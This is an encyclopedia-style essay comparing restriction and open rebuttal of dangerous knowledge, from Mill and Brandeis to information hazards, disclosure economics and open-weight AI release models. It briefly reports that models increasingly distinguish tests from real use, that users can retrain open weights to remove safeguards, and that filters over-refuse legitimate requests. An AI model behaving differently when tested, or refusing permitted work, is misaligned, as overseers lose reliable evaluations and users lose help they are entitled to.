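# Restricting or Contesting Dangerous Knowledge and AI Outputs

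## What it means to restrict knowledge and what it means to contest it

A society can deal with a claim, discovery or machine that people consider dangerous in two broad ways. It can restrict it by keeping others from getting hold of it, or contest it by leaving it in the open and answering it. For centuries the debate over the two mostly concerned opinions, including heresies, seditious pamphlets and propaganda. It later extended to technical knowledge from weapons research, genetic sequences and, in the 2020s, AI models. The old arguments do not carry over unchanged, because a recipe cannot be rebutted the way a mistaken opinion can. Four invented cases show the difference.

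If a growing movement falsely teaches that a religious minority is poisoning the country's water, others can rebut the claim with evidence. A chemist can publish tests of the water, a historian can trace the rumour to its source, and some listeners may change their minds. It is hard to determine empirically whether enough of them would, but success would remove most of the danger, which comes from people believing the doctrine.

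A researcher finds that the software DNA suppliers use to screen orders for dangerous sequences misses some of them. Because the finding is true, nobody can honestly rebut it. Public discussion can get the software fixed, but until then everyone who has read about the gap knows it exists. The researcher also has to decide how much to prove. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* warns that demonstrating the threat in practice, rather than describing it in theory, may add to the hazard.

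If someone posts complete, working instructions for making a toxin, critics can rightly call the author wicked, but the instructions will still work. A chemist who said the instructions were wrong would be lying. If they did contain a mistake, pointing it out publicly would be even worse, because it could help someone fix it.

Finally, a company trains an AI model that can break into computer networks on request. The model produces claims and instructions, but it can also act, and rebutting its false claims would not stop an intrusion. Companies already have to decide how to handle dangerous capabilities in biology. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis of research with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025. They did so after pre-release tests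 could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

### From a label to a criminal ban

Restriction covers any measure that keeps people from obtaining a claim, an instruction, an AI output or an AI model. Contestation means leaving the material available and answering it in public with rebuttal, correction or evidence.

Restriction in this sense is broader than what philosophers usually call censorship. Hrishikesh Joshi's *The Censor's Burden* defines censorship as an intentional act that stops a claim from getting across or penalizes people for voicing it. The act responds to what the speaker says, and it can target sincere speakers too. A lecturer who quiets a chattering class is not censoring anyone, and neither is a website that deletes spam. Joshi counts companies as well as officials as possible censors, and even people who enforce a social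 norm, if the penalties for speaking are heavy enough. This definition fits the poisoned-water doctrine well, but it fits the toxin recipe and the hacking model rather badly, since neither is an opinion.

Censors also differ in their motives. A ruler may hide evidence of prosperity abroad simply to stay in power. A better-intentioned censor may want to protect the public from error or prevent harm. A censor who wants to prevent harm does not have to think the claim is false. Joshi cites James Fitzjames Stephen, a Victorian critic of John Stuart Mill, who pointed out in 1874 that an authority may silence an opinion *because* it is true. This is normally the case when technical material is restricted. Mill's warning that the silenced view may be right, and the American judge Louis Brandeis's preference for more speech, hardly apply to a recipe that everyone agrees will work.

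Between a free reply and a prison sentence lie a number of intermediate measures, and different people hold the power to use them.

| Measure | What it does | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Leaves the material up and attaches a warning, a correction or a mark of origin | Author, journal, platform, AI company; a state can require it |
| Redaction | Publishes the material without its most dangerous part | Author, journal, company, state |
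| Delay | Holds the material back while others study misuse or prepare defences | Author, journal, AI company; a state by order |
| Managed access | Gives the material only to vetted users under stated conditions | Journal or data archive, AI company, state |
| Removal | Takes down public material or ends a service | Platform, company; a state by order |
| Criminal ban | Punishes people for making, sharing or holding the material | State only |

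Labelling is close to contestation, since the reader still gets all the information. Redaction can be voluntary. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes how scientists who believed they had found a new type of botulinum toxin asked to publish without depositing its genetic sequence in a public archive, and the journal agreed. States can impose restrictions by classifying research or putting it under export control, as the Dutch government attempted with work on H5N1 bird flu. In the same affair, a US advisory board recommended that two papers stay unpublished, which is weaker than a prior restraint, a government order that stops publication before it happens.

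Delay takes several forms. Computer security has a norm of keeping quiet about a flaw until a fix exists, and the researcher who knows about the DNA-screening gap could follow it by telling the software's makers first. Staged release means publishing a system in steps, with time between them to study misuse or prepare defences. Giving selected defenders a capability during that time, before the public gets it, creates a defender-first window. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on AI in cybersecurity, describes approaches for developers ranging from promoting access, through managing it, to denying it by default, and says that defenders should still benefit under all of them. It acknowledges that managed access takes a good deal of administration and may keep a useful tool from many who need it.

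Bostrom notes that people can also respond to a dangerous field by investing less in discovering things there. Which options are available depends largely on timing. Before an experiment, the scientist and the funder can choose any of them. Once a paper is out, redaction is pointless and only removal or punishment remains, though other people already have copies. Lewis and colleagues add that a loud dispute at that stage draws attention to the finding, so they advise deciding early.

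### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the subject's main term in *Information Hazards* (2011). An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The poisoned-water doctrine can get people killed, but it is not an information hazard because it is false, and Bostrom deliberately excludes false information. He also does not estimate how common or serious such hazards are, or how they compare with the benefits of knowledge. His paper supplies a useful vocabulary, but a long list of possible harms is not by itself a reason to restrict anything.

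Some of his types concern the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the toxin recipe. An idea hazard can arise without such details. The thought of using fission in a bomb may be enough for a well-prepared team, and a demonstration that a bomb works shows every rival that the effort can succeed. Redaction therefore removes data but usually leaves the idea intact. Readers of a paper on the DNA-screening gap would still learn that the gap exists, even with the details blacked out.

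An attention hazard can arise even from information that is already public. Bostrom explains that someone who wants to do harm has countless methods to choose from, most of them poor, so anyone who points out the potent ones shortens the search. The more closely defenders focus their discussion on the worst weaknesses, the more an enemy can learn from it. Lewis and colleagues give two historical examples. The public renunciation of germ warfare in the Geneva protocols suggested to Japan that Western powers thought such weapons useful, and American worry about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to begin its own programme.

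This hazard weighs against both contestation and restriction. Answering a claim repeats it, and warning about it shows people where to look. Bostrom observes that clumsy suppression also tends to backfire, since an adversary who notices the concealment will infer that the secret is worth having. His example is *Spycatcher*, a book he considers rather dull, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. It is hard to tell how often this happens. Nonlinear's *We summarized the top info hazard articles*, a digest by a group that starts charitable projects, notes that accounts of the effect recycle about ten core examples, and that successful suppressions leave nothing to count.

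Other types in the list concern the kind of harm. An enemy hazard exists when an opponent grows stronger by learning something, including something that one's own research produced. A development hazard exists when progress in a field creates a capability that many kinds of people could abuse or cause accidents with, whether or not there is a particular opponent. The hacking model is a fair example. An ideological hazard arises when information combines with false beliefs or partial knowledge to mislead someone. Bostrom imagines a man who obeys a scripture to the letter but does not know that it commands him to drink sea water. Telling him about the command would give him accurate information that might kill him. In cases like that, Bostrom suggests, the remedy may be more information rather than less, which is about the closest his typology comes to recommending contestation.

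### Hosted models, open weights and other routes to the same capability

With AI models, the choice depends heavily on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and users send it requests over the internet. The provider can therefore watch for abuse, filter requests and answers, or close an account. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to risk, lists monitoring, throttling, revoking, patching and retiring as the available controls. Filters make mistakes in both directions. One such mistake is over-refusal, in which the model turns down a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one, as when a nurse asks about a lethal dose.

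Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it responds. A model has open weights when its developer publishes those numbers for anyone to download, run and modify. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, stress that a company can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back. After release, the company also can't see how people use the model. Users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards and share the altered version, or strip out any label that marks the output as machine-made, and later fixes reach only those who install them. Z.AI, a Chinese company and one of the two organisations behind the framework, publishes open models itself, which makes these admissions more credible than they would be from a competitor. However, according to the framework, the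 largest models need so much computing power and expertise that, for now, mainly well-resourced actors can misuse them.

None of this settles whether developers should publish weights, which is still disputed in 2026. Tse and colleagues also list benefits of openness: outsiders can audit a model, hospitals can keep patient data on their own premises, and small countries need not depend on a few foreign firms. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks after release as international and irreversible, so people who had no part in one developer's decision have to live with it.

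Most dangerous knowledge is dual use, meaning that it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Knowing about the DNA-screening gap can help a supplier fix it or a criminal exploit it. The hacking model finds flaws for anyone who runs it, including a company testing its own network. Restricting such knowledge therefore always sacrifices some benefits. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) states that AI developers who cannot give different users different abilities must either accept the misuse or forfeit the benefits. In biology, Lewis and colleagues find no clearly bounded set of facts that could only do harm.

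Uplift, the measure of how much a model adds to the danger, is how much better a person performs a harmful task with the model than with the other sources available. A model that recites a textbook gives no uplift to someone who owns the textbook. Lewis and colleagues apply much the same test to publications. They compare a dangerous project to a puzzle in which the piece that is hardest to find carries the most hazard. Often that piece is tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by practice and cannot get from written instructions, so the toxin recipe may be less dangerous than it looks. Only trials can show whether a model that answers questions at every step can make up for missing practice.

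A substitute is another route to the same capability, such as a rival model, a leak or an independent discovery. *Asymmetry by Design* names three that limit what any AI company achieves by holding back a cyber tool: attackers can turn to open models slightly behind the best ones, steal an advanced model, or build their own. Lewis and colleagues think that whether it is worth restricting something others will soon find anyway depends on who the adversaries are. If they are few and highly skilled, like foreign intelligence services, they probably know it already, so restriction can be useless and wide publication mostly helps the defenders. If they are many and unskilled, restriction can be effective, because many amateurs would never find even an easily rediscovered insight on their own, and publishing it would help them considerably.

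### The kinds of evidence

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI systems improve quickly while evidence of their risks arrives slowly, so acting early may entrench measures that don't work, and waiting for proof may leave people unprotected. Older kinds of dangerous knowledge pose a milder version of this problem, and the evidence on both varies widely in kind.

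Philosophical and legal argument can establish who bears the burden of proof and what a censor would have to know to be justified, but not how often bans succeed. Mathematical models show which quantities success depends on, such as how soon a rival will make the same discovery, but someone still has to supply the numbers. History provides evidence from real bans, but the record is skewed because the secrets that were kept are the hardest to find. A government that bans a book also usually does several other things in the same year, which makes the ban's effects hard to isolate. Statistical comparisons can correct for some of these problems.

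Randomised experiments give the clearest evidence about cause, but they measure only what happens over hours or weeks to volunteers who read a correction or attempt a task with an AI model's help, and no ethical experiment lets a participant finish a weapon. Tests on the models themselves can show that a safeguard fails, but they give much weaker evidence that it holds, particularly since models now more often distinguish a test from real use, as Bengio and colleagues report. The record of released models covers real use, but only over a short period. Providers have logs for hosted models, but nobody has them for downloaded ones, so a lack of reported harm is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Surveys measure what the public will tolerate and what experts expect, though the experts may be wrong.

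## Arguments for answering speech rather than silencing it, and their limits

The case for contestation usually starts from the second chapter of a short Victorian book. John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), argued that no government may silence an opinion, even with the whole public behind it. If everyone in the world but one person agreed on something, he wrote, they would have no more right to silence that person than that person would have to silence them. He rested this mainly on what listeners lose, including listeners not yet born. His summary has four premises:

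1. A silenced opinion may be true, and anyone who rules this out assumes that they cannot be wrong.
2. A false opinion often contains part of the truth, and the prevailing one seldom contains all of it, so people find the missing part only when the two collide.
3. People who never hear a true opinion challenged hold it as a prejudice, with little grasp of the reasons for it.
4. In time they lose its meaning as well, and it stops affecting how they live.

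### The censor may be wrong

Mill anticipated an objection to the first premise. Governments' fallible judgement leads them to impose bad taxes and fight unjust wars, but nobody concludes that they should never tax or fight. On this view, fallibility should not stop them from suppressing an opinion they honestly think harmful either. Mill answered that relying on an opinion because nobody has managed to refute it is very different from assuming it is true in order to stop people from trying, because a government that bans attempts at refutation removes its own grounds for confidence in the opinion.

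That is a good answer, but it proves less than he wanted. Huemer (2022), in *When to Suppress Speech*, treats suppression as a bet. He doesn't use algebra, but his argument can be put that way. Suppose a censor thinks a view is false with probability *p*, and suppressing it does good *B* if it is false and harm *C* if it is true. The bet is worth taking whenever *pB* exceeds (1 − *p*)*C*. The mere possibility of error rules out suppression at every level of confidence only if *C* is infinite, and Huemer sees no reason to think it is.

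He then gives the premise better support. Controversy shows that people in general are unreliable on a question, and political psychologists find that people weigh political evidence with heavy bias. Past censors also have a dismal record, such as the Church on the motion of the earth and communist governments on communism. He concludes that the temptation to censor is some evidence that the censor is mistaken. The historical argument is weaker than it sounds, because people remember silenced truths much better than silenced errors.

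Joshi's version of the argument applies even to an unbiased, well-informed censor. Someone who knows where tonight's dinner is may drive there, but should still read a message from the friend they are meeting, because people are sometimes wrong about what they think they know. Banning criticism is like switching off the phone. A ban also becomes harder to justify over time. If censors had stopped all criticism of Newtonian physics in 1859, people today would have less reason to believe it than Victorians did, because nobody would know what the critics would have found.

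Of the four invented cases, only the poisoned-water doctrine fits this premise well. Officials who banned it would very probably be right that the minority is innocent, but the ban would make it harder to learn of a real contamination later. Stephen's objection applies to the DNA-screening gap and the toxin recipe, which people withhold because the information is true, and an intrusion by the hacking model is not a claim. If a website takes down the recipe in the mistaken belief that it works, the public loses only a faulty recipe.

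### The uses of error and opposition

The second premise also suits the poisoned-water doctrine, perhaps better than the first. People may really be falling ill, from a corroded main or a factory upstream, and those spreading the rumour may be blaming the wrong culprit. Officials who silence everyone who mentions bad water suppress the real complaint along with the slander, whereas a chemist who tests the water in public can separate them. Neither the toxin recipe nor the finding about the screening software has a false part that debate could remove to leave something better.

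Mill conceded an exception to the third premise. He agreed that students can learn geometry without ever meeting anyone who denies the theorems, because in mathematics all the argument is on one side. He did not extend this exception to natural science, where some other explanation of the same facts is always possible. That is a reason to debate the theory behind a chemical reaction, but hardly a reason to circulate the quantities and steps, because people can understand that a recipe works without hearing from someone who sincerely denies it.

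The premise applies differently to the DNA-screening gap. "Our software catches dangerous orders" is the kind of belief that turns into dogma when nobody is allowed to attack it. Suppliers will repeat it to regulators, and regulators to ministers, long after anyone last checked it. The premise therefore supports telling people that the software fails, but it does not require anyone to publish which sequences get through. A company that runs the hacking model against its own network is also testing a comfortable belief about its defences, and it can do so without giving the model to strangers.

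### Corn-dealers, communists and time to reply

Mill set a limit in the third chapter of On Liberty. He held that a newspaper should be free to print the opinion that corn-dealers starve the poor, but that someone who delivers it to an angry crowd outside a corn-dealer's house, or hands it round there on a placard, may deserve punishment. Even if the words are identical, outside the house they instigate an attack, and the crowd is unlikely to wait for the corn-dealer's reply.

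Louis Brandeis turned a similar idea into a legal test in *Whitney v. California* (1927). The US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Anita Whitney, who had attended a meeting to organise a branch of the Communist Party. Brandeis agreed with the result but wrote his own opinion, which the National Constitution Center's *Whitney v. California* reprints at length. He argued that a state may suppress speech only if it has reasonable grounds to fear a serious evil that may arrive before full discussion is possible. Where there is time to expose the falsehood, he wrote, "the remedy to be applied is more speech, not enforced silence". Because the evil must be serious as well as imminent, he doubted that a state could make it a felony to join a society teaching that walkers may cross other people's unfenced land, even if trespass were about to follow.

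Both tests handle the poisoned-water doctrine well. Its opponents have time to answer a pamphlet, but not a speech to a mob outside the minority's place of worship. Brandeis's test handles the toxin recipe less well. Years may pass between its posting and its use, so the danger is not imminent, but no reply in that time would stop the chemistry from working. Read literally, his test would protect the recipe until someone was about to use it. That seems wrong, and it happens because he used time as a stand-in for whether an answer could avert the harm. Time does help with the DNA-screening gap, but suppliers need it to fix the gap rather than to reply. The hacking model may finish an intrusion before anyone knows about it, which would leave no time for discussion.

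The first two premises assume a claim that people can dispute, and all four assume an audience able to judge, though Mill's standard for that audience was surprisingly low. He thought ninety-nine people in a hundred incapable of judging any matter that is not self-evident, and he expected debate to work on calm bystanders while often making partisans worse. Brandeis added that debate needs time. Persuading the bystanders is often enough to counter a doctrine, since a movement that cannot recruit is much less dangerous. But a dangerous instruction needs only one user, so debate over a toxin recipe fails if it convinces ninety-nine readers that the recipe is wicked and the hundredth makes the toxin.

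The passage on the sale of poisons in the book's last chapter is a better guide to such cases than anything in the chapter on discussion. Mill reasoned that the state could rightly ban poisons if people used them only for murder, but people also need them for innocent and useful purposes. He would require a warning label and a register in which the seller records the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, the exact quality and quantity, and the buyer's stated purpose. A buyer without a prescription might also have to bring a witness. Mill opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale because that would make lawful purchases expensive and sometimes impossible.

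This resembles managed access with few refusals and very good logs. He was writing about substances, so applying his view to information extends it. A company that hosts a hacking model could keep such a register, but the publisher of an open-weight model could not. A register also works by making detection likely, which helps little if the first crime could kill thousands.

### What survives when no rebuttal is possible

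People can be badly wrong about how dangerous a recipe is, even when it works and so can't be refuted. Some governments suppress opinions as harmful without claiming that the opinions are false. Mill replied that "the usefulness of an opinion is itself matter of opinion", so such a government still needs to be right about the harm. Brandeis gave an example of getting it wrong: "Men feared witches and burnt women." The bet that Huemer describes still applies to the toxin recipe if *p* now stands for the chance that the recipe is as dangerous as the censor fears. A censor who overestimates *p* deprives lawful users of whatever they would have gained and gets no safety in return.

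Judgements of danger can also become outdated. Joshi observes that a belief which helps a society in wartime may not help it in peace, so someone has to keep testing the claim that silence is beneficial, which secrecy makes difficult. For technical material, this can mean letting outsiders examine the reasons for a restriction even when they cannot publish the material itself, so that a biologist who thinks officials have overestimated a technique's danger can tell them.

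Restriction also deprives defenders of information. If the people who know about the DNA-screening gap tell nobody, suppliers will go on trusting the software. Joshi compares a censor to someone who hides evidence of a murder, leading a court to convict the wrong suspect. The court acts reasonably on the evidence it has, and the person who hid the rest shares the blame. A software maker that concealed the gap would likewise bear some responsibility for a dangerous order that a supplier shipped in good faith.

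One compromise is to share dangerous knowledge only with the people who defend against it, and Mill discussed a version of this. The Catholic Church, he reported, let trusted clergy read heretical books in order to answer them, while lay people needed special permission. He granted that this gave the clergy the knowledge they needed. But he objected that it left everyone else dependent on them, and that in the modern world nobody could keep what the instructed read from reaching the uninstructed. Anyone who designs a managed-access scheme still has to answer this second objection, about leaks.

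Joshi does not oppose all censorship. He thinks it is easier to justify when its effects are local, when the censor has far better evidence than everyone else, or when the claim matters little to wider inquiry. By these standards, deleting the quantities from one toxin recipe is fairly easy to justify. Classifying a whole branch of microbiology as secret is hard to justify, since thousands of people contribute to what anyone knows about it.

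### The case for restricting some speech anyway

Huemer mostly defends open debate, but he thinks private bodies such as platforms, universities and employers should suppress lies (statements the speaker does not believe) about matters of objective fact. They should leave sincere opinions alone, however bad. He sets aside the question of what the law allows. In his view, answering a false claim works only if the people at risk of believing it will listen to a reply and can assess it rationally, and many will not. People enjoy shocking stories and like to think the worst of their opponents, and liars can tailor stories to those tastes because they are not limited to the facts, as honest writers are. His main example is QAnon, an anonymous internet personality who posed as a senior US official and attracted millions of followers with tales of a secret cabal.

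He tests this against five costs of suppression. The censor may be wrong. Silenced people may withdraw into their own circles and stop trusting the institution that silenced them. Debaters get lazy when they can win by appealing to whoever holds power. Cautious speakers avoid subjects near the forbidden one, which he calls penumbral suppression and others call a chilling effect. And a society that stops arguing loses its peaceful way of handling disagreement. He argues that all five weigh much less against removing lies, partly because liars don't sincerely believe what they say and so have less reason to resent its removal.

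The poisoned-water movement shows a problem with his argument. The person who invented the story may be a liar, but most of the followers believe it. Removing the story silences them too, and they will react with distrust, as he predicts sincere people do. The harm he discounts when a liar is silenced therefore still occurs among the followers. He admits that partisans may abuse the rule by calling their opponents liars, and he relies on honest moderators to resist. He also acknowledges that his evidence that engagement works is anecdotal. It includes a report by the musician Daryl Davis that he led forty to sixty people directly out of the Ku Klux Klan by talking with them. Nobody counts the conversations that failed, so randomised experiments on rebuttal are a better guide to how often it persuades.

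Neil Levy, in *Why no-platforming is sometimes a justifiable position* (2019), defends refusing a platform to some speakers because an invitation is itself evidence. His argument would hold even for an audience of good reasoners. Philosophers call this kind of evidence higher-order, because it bears on whether a view deserves to be taken seriously rather than on the view's subject matter. Suppose a respected university invites the leader of the poisoned-water movement to debate a chemist, and the chemist wins every exchange. The audience has still learned that the university thought the question worth debating, and the chemist can't undo that by rebutting the leader's arguments. Levy grants that suppressing speech has drawbacks and claims only that this consideration is sometimes weighty enough to justify it.

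The argument is sound, but it applies mainly to respected institutions. An invitation from an obscure website gives the audience no information, so the argument supports declining to host a speaker but doesn't support a ban.

Withdrawing an invitation is also evidence, and it can count in favor of the silenced view. Huemer notes that some students will infer that the view's critics had no good reply. Sokal, in *Academic Freedom, No-Platforming, and Appeals to "Disciplinary Competence"* (2026), argues that people can invoke "settled science" or scholarly competence to disguise the suppression of dissent on ideological grounds. He would have universities decide whether a view is plainly wrong by the evidence rather than by which group currently dominates a discipline. Levy, in *Refusing debate*, finds that a university's roles in teaching, research and civil society create duties about open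 speech that sometimes conflict.

Neither philosopher discusses instructions, but the legal scholar Eugene Volokh does, as part of what he calls crime-facilitating speech. Stanford CIS (2004), announcing one of his talks, gives his definition as any communication that, intentionally or not, conveys information that makes it easier or safer for some people to commit crimes, torts, acts of war or suicide, or to get away with them. This covers the toxin recipe, but also the report on the DNA-screening gap and many chemistry textbooks. Volokh's *Crime-Facilitating Speech* therefore describes valuable uses as well as harmful ones. Such speech helps people with lawful activities and helps citizens take part in public debate, sometimes by showing them how criminals could commit a crime. For example, a voter can hardly judge a law on DNA screening without knowing that the screening can fail.

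He concludes that the law should generally protect this speech, with three exceptions. The first, as Princeton CITP's *Recommended Reading* reports it, covers speakers who inform only a handful of listeners, knowing that those listeners will probably use the information for a crime or to avoid being punished for one. The second is kinds of speech with almost no lawful use. The third is information that could do extraordinary harm, on the scale of a plague or a nuclear attack, even if it also has lawful uses. A recipe for a mass-casualty toxin could fall under the third exception even though some toxicologists would have a use for it.

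Opponents can reply that officials will stretch "extraordinary harm" to cover whatever embarrasses them. Huemer's list of bad censors includes the Nixon administration, which tried to silence Daniel Ellsberg during the Vietnam War. Outsiders who cannot see the withheld material cannot easily tell whether officials are preventing harm or avoiding embarrassment, and they may come to distrust secrecy in both cases. Vague rules are also likely to have a chilling effect, because a microbiologist who does not know exactly what is forbidden will avoid permitted work that seems close to it. These are serious reasons for narrow rules and outside review.

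### Advocacy and instruction in American law

In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court adopted much of Brandeis's argument. As the National Constitution Center summarises the rule, government generally may not restrict speech unless the speech is directed at causing immediate lawless action and is likely to cause it. A speaker may therefore praise revolution in the abstract, and the poisoned-water preacher has broad protection until a crowd is ready to act.

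In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court considered whether a publisher could be sued over instructions for committing a crime. A murderer had followed *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, and the victims' families sued its publisher for aiding and abetting. The publisher conceded, for the purposes of the argument, that it had intended criminals to use the book. The judges held that the First Amendment did not bar the suit, since detailed instruction given with that intent is not abstract advocacy, and the publisher later settled. The concession makes the ruling narrow, because few publishers will admit to such an intent. The case also did not make the book disappear. The Berkman Center's *Volokh Speaks on Crime-Facilitating Speech*, notes from a talk, mentions that a web search turned up about eight copies.

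According to Stanford CIS, the Supreme Court had never directly addressed crime-facilitating speech as of 2004. The disputes over a hydrogen-bomb article in *The Progressive* and over Daniel Bernstein's encryption code both ended without a Supreme Court ruling.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* raised the question of whether an AI model's output counts as speech. A mother brought the suit in Florida after her teenage son, who had used the company's chatbots heavily, died by suicide. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed and declined to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. She did allow the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech. As a trial judge's preliminary ruling, her decision does not bind other courts.

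Whether AI output counts as speech will affect what a state may order. If it does, a law requiring a company to block a model's political opinions would face something like the *Brandenburg* test, and a law requiring it to block toxin instructions would face the unsettled questions that Volokh raised. A company that chooses to filter its own hosted model faces neither obstacle, because the First Amendment restrains only the government.

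## Mathematical models of withholding and release

A company or government that may lawfully withhold something dangerous still has to work out whether doing so would make anyone safer. Several researchers have modelled this question, some in words and some in equations, but hardly anyone has measured the quantities in the models.

### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether publishing research that people could misuse increases or decreases misuse. They leave out the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth, so publication can still be worthwhile even when it lowers security.

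How much publication helps attackers depends largely on whether they would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from other attackers, and on whether they can understand the research and have whatever else the project needs. Publication therefore makes the most difference to people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. The scientific insight in a publication matters most to very capable groups, who can write their own code from it. Published code helps less skilled groups, and a trained model's weights help those who cannot afford to train one.

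The same considerations apply to defenders, who also need a remedy. Publication helps them if it gets more people working on a remedy, if an effective one exists, and if it can spread easily. Software flaws generally meet all three conditions. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it over the internet. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to give up the master-key system. Publishing nuclear engineering research helps defenders even less, because the design of a uranium centrifuge does not help people build better bunkers.

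By these standards, the DNA-screening gap resembles a software flaw if suppliers update promptly. The toxin recipe resembles the centrifuge unless someone can use it to develop an antidote.

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote after a dispute over GPT-2, a text generator whose largest version OpenAI held back for part of 2019. Critics borrowed an argument from computer security, that defenders need open access to study a threat. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that many misuses of AI exploit social habits rather than code. Criminals had recently used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive over the telephone, exploiting the way people recognise each other by voice, which nobody can patch. Detection software may not help much either, because someone would have to run it on private calls and put up with false alarms. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication lowers security in a significant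 fraction of AI cases, and more often than it does for software flaws.

That conclusion fits voice cloning better than it fits the hacking model. Software is the easiest thing to patch, so the lessons of computer security still apply when an AI model's dangerous skill is finding software flaws. They apply only partly, because a patch does not protect a hospital that never installs it.

### How long to keep a software flaw quiet

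Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, model how long people who know of a software flaw should keep quiet while the vendor prepares a fix. A social planner, who cares about the total cost to everyone, sets a protected period before disclosure, and the vendor then decides when to release a patch. Left alone, the vendor typically releases the patch later than is best for society, presumably because its customers suffer much of the damage from attacks. The planner therefore shortens the protected period to hurry the vendor, and sometimes the patch appears on the day of disclosure.

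A longer period does not always produce a better patch. Some users can protect themselves with a work-around once they know about the flaw. This gives the planner more leverage and a reason to shorten the period further, but it can increase total losses, because users with a work-around impose losses on those without one. For the researcher who found the DNA-screening gap, the main lesson is that promising the software's maker to stay silent indefinitely may delay the fix.

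*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* adds a hacker who searches for unknown flaws and users who decide whether an update is worth installing. Releasing the update discloses the flaw, which exposes users who are slow to update. In this game, disclosure can be the best policy only if searching takes the hacker little effort. If searching takes a lot of effort, an undisclosed flaw may stay hidden. AI models that find flaws easily would therefore strengthen the case for disclosure, since fewer flaws would stay hidden for long.

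### Whom a delay holds back

A whole AI model is harder to handle than a single flaw, because no patch deals with everything it can do. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, supposes that a laboratory has already built a dual-use model, and asks which of four policies a social planner would prefer:

- **Controlled access.** The laboratory offers only a hosted model or managed access.
- **A defender-first window.** Selected defenders get the model first, and the laboratory publishes the weights later, on a date it has committed to.
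- **Safeguarded open weights.** The laboratory publishes the weights at once, with default safeguards.
- **Minimally restricted open weights.** The laboratory publishes them at once with few safeguards or none.

Three groups respond to the choice. Sophisticated adversaries, such as a state agency or an organised criminal group, can look for a substitute by stealing a model, using a rival one, copying a hosted model's behaviour or buying access through intermediaries. Opportunistic adversaries usually misuse a model only if it is easy to get. The defenders are a large, scattered population of software maintainers and other organisations, many of them poor.

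In Commey's model, sophisticated adversaries and defenders under controlled access each wait a random time for an adequate substitute. These times are exponentially distributed, so a group's chance of finding a substitute in the next week does not depend on how long it has already searched. A single rate describes each group, and the average wait is one divided by that rate. The baseline rates are 0.95 a year for the adversaries and 0.70 for the defenders, so the average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, its rate is the sum of the rates for each route.

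He then measures each group's access over time, discounting later years. A group that finds substitutes at rate λ gets λ/(λ + ρ) of the access that immediate release would have given it, where ρ is the discount rate. At his baseline discount rate of 0.35, this share is 73 per cent for the adversaries and 67 per cent for the defenders. The share rises with λ, so restriction gives sophisticated adversaries an advantage in access exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do. In that case, a laboratory that withholds a model for safety could delay defenders such as hospitals more than adversaries such as spy agencies.

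### Why faster adversaries do not settle the matter

Commey points out that this result concerns access, not welfare. Suppose a planner cares about capability *t* years from now. By then, release has added *q*e^(−λt) to a group's expected capability, where *q* is how useful the model is to that group. With his baseline rates and equal usefulness, release adds 0.39*q* for sophisticated adversaries and 0.50*q* for defenders after one year. But opportunistic adversaries have hardly any other way to get access, so their λ is close to zero and they gain nearly all of *q*, which may be more than either of the other groups gains.

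The model may also be more useful to one side than to the other. In one of his examples, the adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as the defenders but get five times as much use from the model. Release then adds slightly more for the adversaries than for the defenders (0.68 against 0.61). Uplift trials try to measure something close to the model's usefulness to an attacker, which can't be inferred from the substitution rates.

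In a simplified version, where harm rises in proportion to capability, Commey finds at most one tipping point. It depends on θ, which is the net loss from release if sophisticated adversaries would otherwise never get the capability, divided by all the harm they would do with it. If θ is between 0 and 1, release becomes the better policy once the adversaries' rate exceeds ρθ/(1 − θ). With ρ at 0.35 and θ at 0.75, for example, the tipping point is a rate of 1.05 a year, or an average wait of a little over eleven months. If opportunists would do enough damage, θ is above 1 and withholding is better however fast the sophisticated adversaries are. If release has large enough benefits, θ is below 0 and release is better even if those adversaries have no other way to get the capability.

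In the extreme case, an adversary already holds a substitute for the model. Withholding the model does not reduce that adversary's capability, but it still keeps the model from opportunists and defenders. Commey concludes that restriction is then justified only if the misuse and lasting losses it prevents outweigh the protection it gives up.

### Which policy wins, and how far the answer depends on the inputs

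For the full comparison, Commey assumes that harm grows more than proportionally as the gap between adversaries and defenders widens, and he adds a one-time penalty for publishing weights, which nobody can withdraw afterwards. He then varies thirteen inputs together across 2,048 combinations, spread evenly over ranges he chose.

| Policy | Welfare at the baseline (higher is better) | Share of the 2,048 combinations in which it is best |
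|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.955 | 6.8% |

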